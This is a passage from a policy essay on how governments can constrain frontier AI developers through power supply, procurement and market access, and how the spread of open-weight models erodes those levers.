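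Electricity is another necessity that states control. Singapore stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022, and Ireland's grid operator largely stopped connecting new ones around Dublin from 2021. A Texas law of 2025 requires the largest new users to be able to cut their demand in an emergency. Governments can therefore delay a data centre or switch part of it off. But they have done so to protect power supplies, and officials cannot tell from an electricity meter whether a building is training a dangerous model or streaming video. A developer that loses one site can also look for another in a different state or country that wants the investment.

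Government purchasing rules can affect which AI systems contractors use, as well as which ones agencies use. In the Anthropic dispute, contracting officers could tell defence contractors and subcontractors to remove Claude from work they did for the department. OpenAI's blueprint would forbid federal agencies to use frontier systems that had not been through a recognised safety evaluation. If the rule also covered contractors, a developer that refused evaluation would lose thousands of private customers as well as the government. The government could impose this rule without developers' agreement or a new kind of penalty.

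Governments' most powerful tool is control over access to the market. The American order against Claude Fable 5 and Italy's order against ChatGPT each changed a leading developer's behavior within days. So governments can stop a large firm, even where they lack a settled standard for doing so.

### When capability spreads

All these levers assume that only a few firms have the capabilities that officials worry about. In 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, lagged the best models of any kind by about four months. In late 2024 it had estimated about a year, but it used a different method, so the two figures are not reliable evidence of a trend.

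Suppose a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Its developer follows the rules and gives it first to hospitals and banks, which need six months to repair their systems. If an equally capable open-weight model is released a year later, the hospitals and banks finish with six months to spare. If it is released after four months, attackers can download it two months before the repairs are complete, even though the developer complied fully.

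Delaying regulated firms also shortens their lead. The longest review in the American AI Security Act, 60 days, would use up about half of a four-month lead if the review held up the release and the open-weight developer was outside the law's reach. This gives American developers a reasonable argument against slow reviews, although a regulator could shorten the delay by starting tests before the developer finishes the model.

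Legal thresholds also become less effective. Suppose that better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ next year and 5 × 10²⁵ the year after, half of California's threshold. Most duties under the American state laws also apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which excludes universities and small start-ups. Legislators could lower both numbers, but the same few inspectors would then have to oversee many more developers.

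Even a developer that falls under the law has less control once it has published a model's weights. Khan notes that incident reporting does not work for open-weight models, because the developer cannot see what people do with their copies. Users can also remove safeguards with further training.

Epoch AI's figure is an average for general ability, and the lag may be longer for the most dangerous skills. The largest open-weight models also need expensive computers to run, which will stop some amateurs but not a foreign intelligence service or a well-funded criminal group. Standards for the leading developers would still give everyone else some warning of what is coming. As the lag shrinks, defences against cyberattacks and disease become more urgent. OpenAI's blueprint acknowledges that no evaluation can remove every risk and asks governments to invest in these defences, whatever the source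 of the threat.

The spread of capability would also make governments less dependent on developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. A defence ministry could run an open-weight model on its own computers and write its own rules for using it, and academics could test it without signing an agreement. But everyone the standards were meant to restrain would also depend less on these companies.
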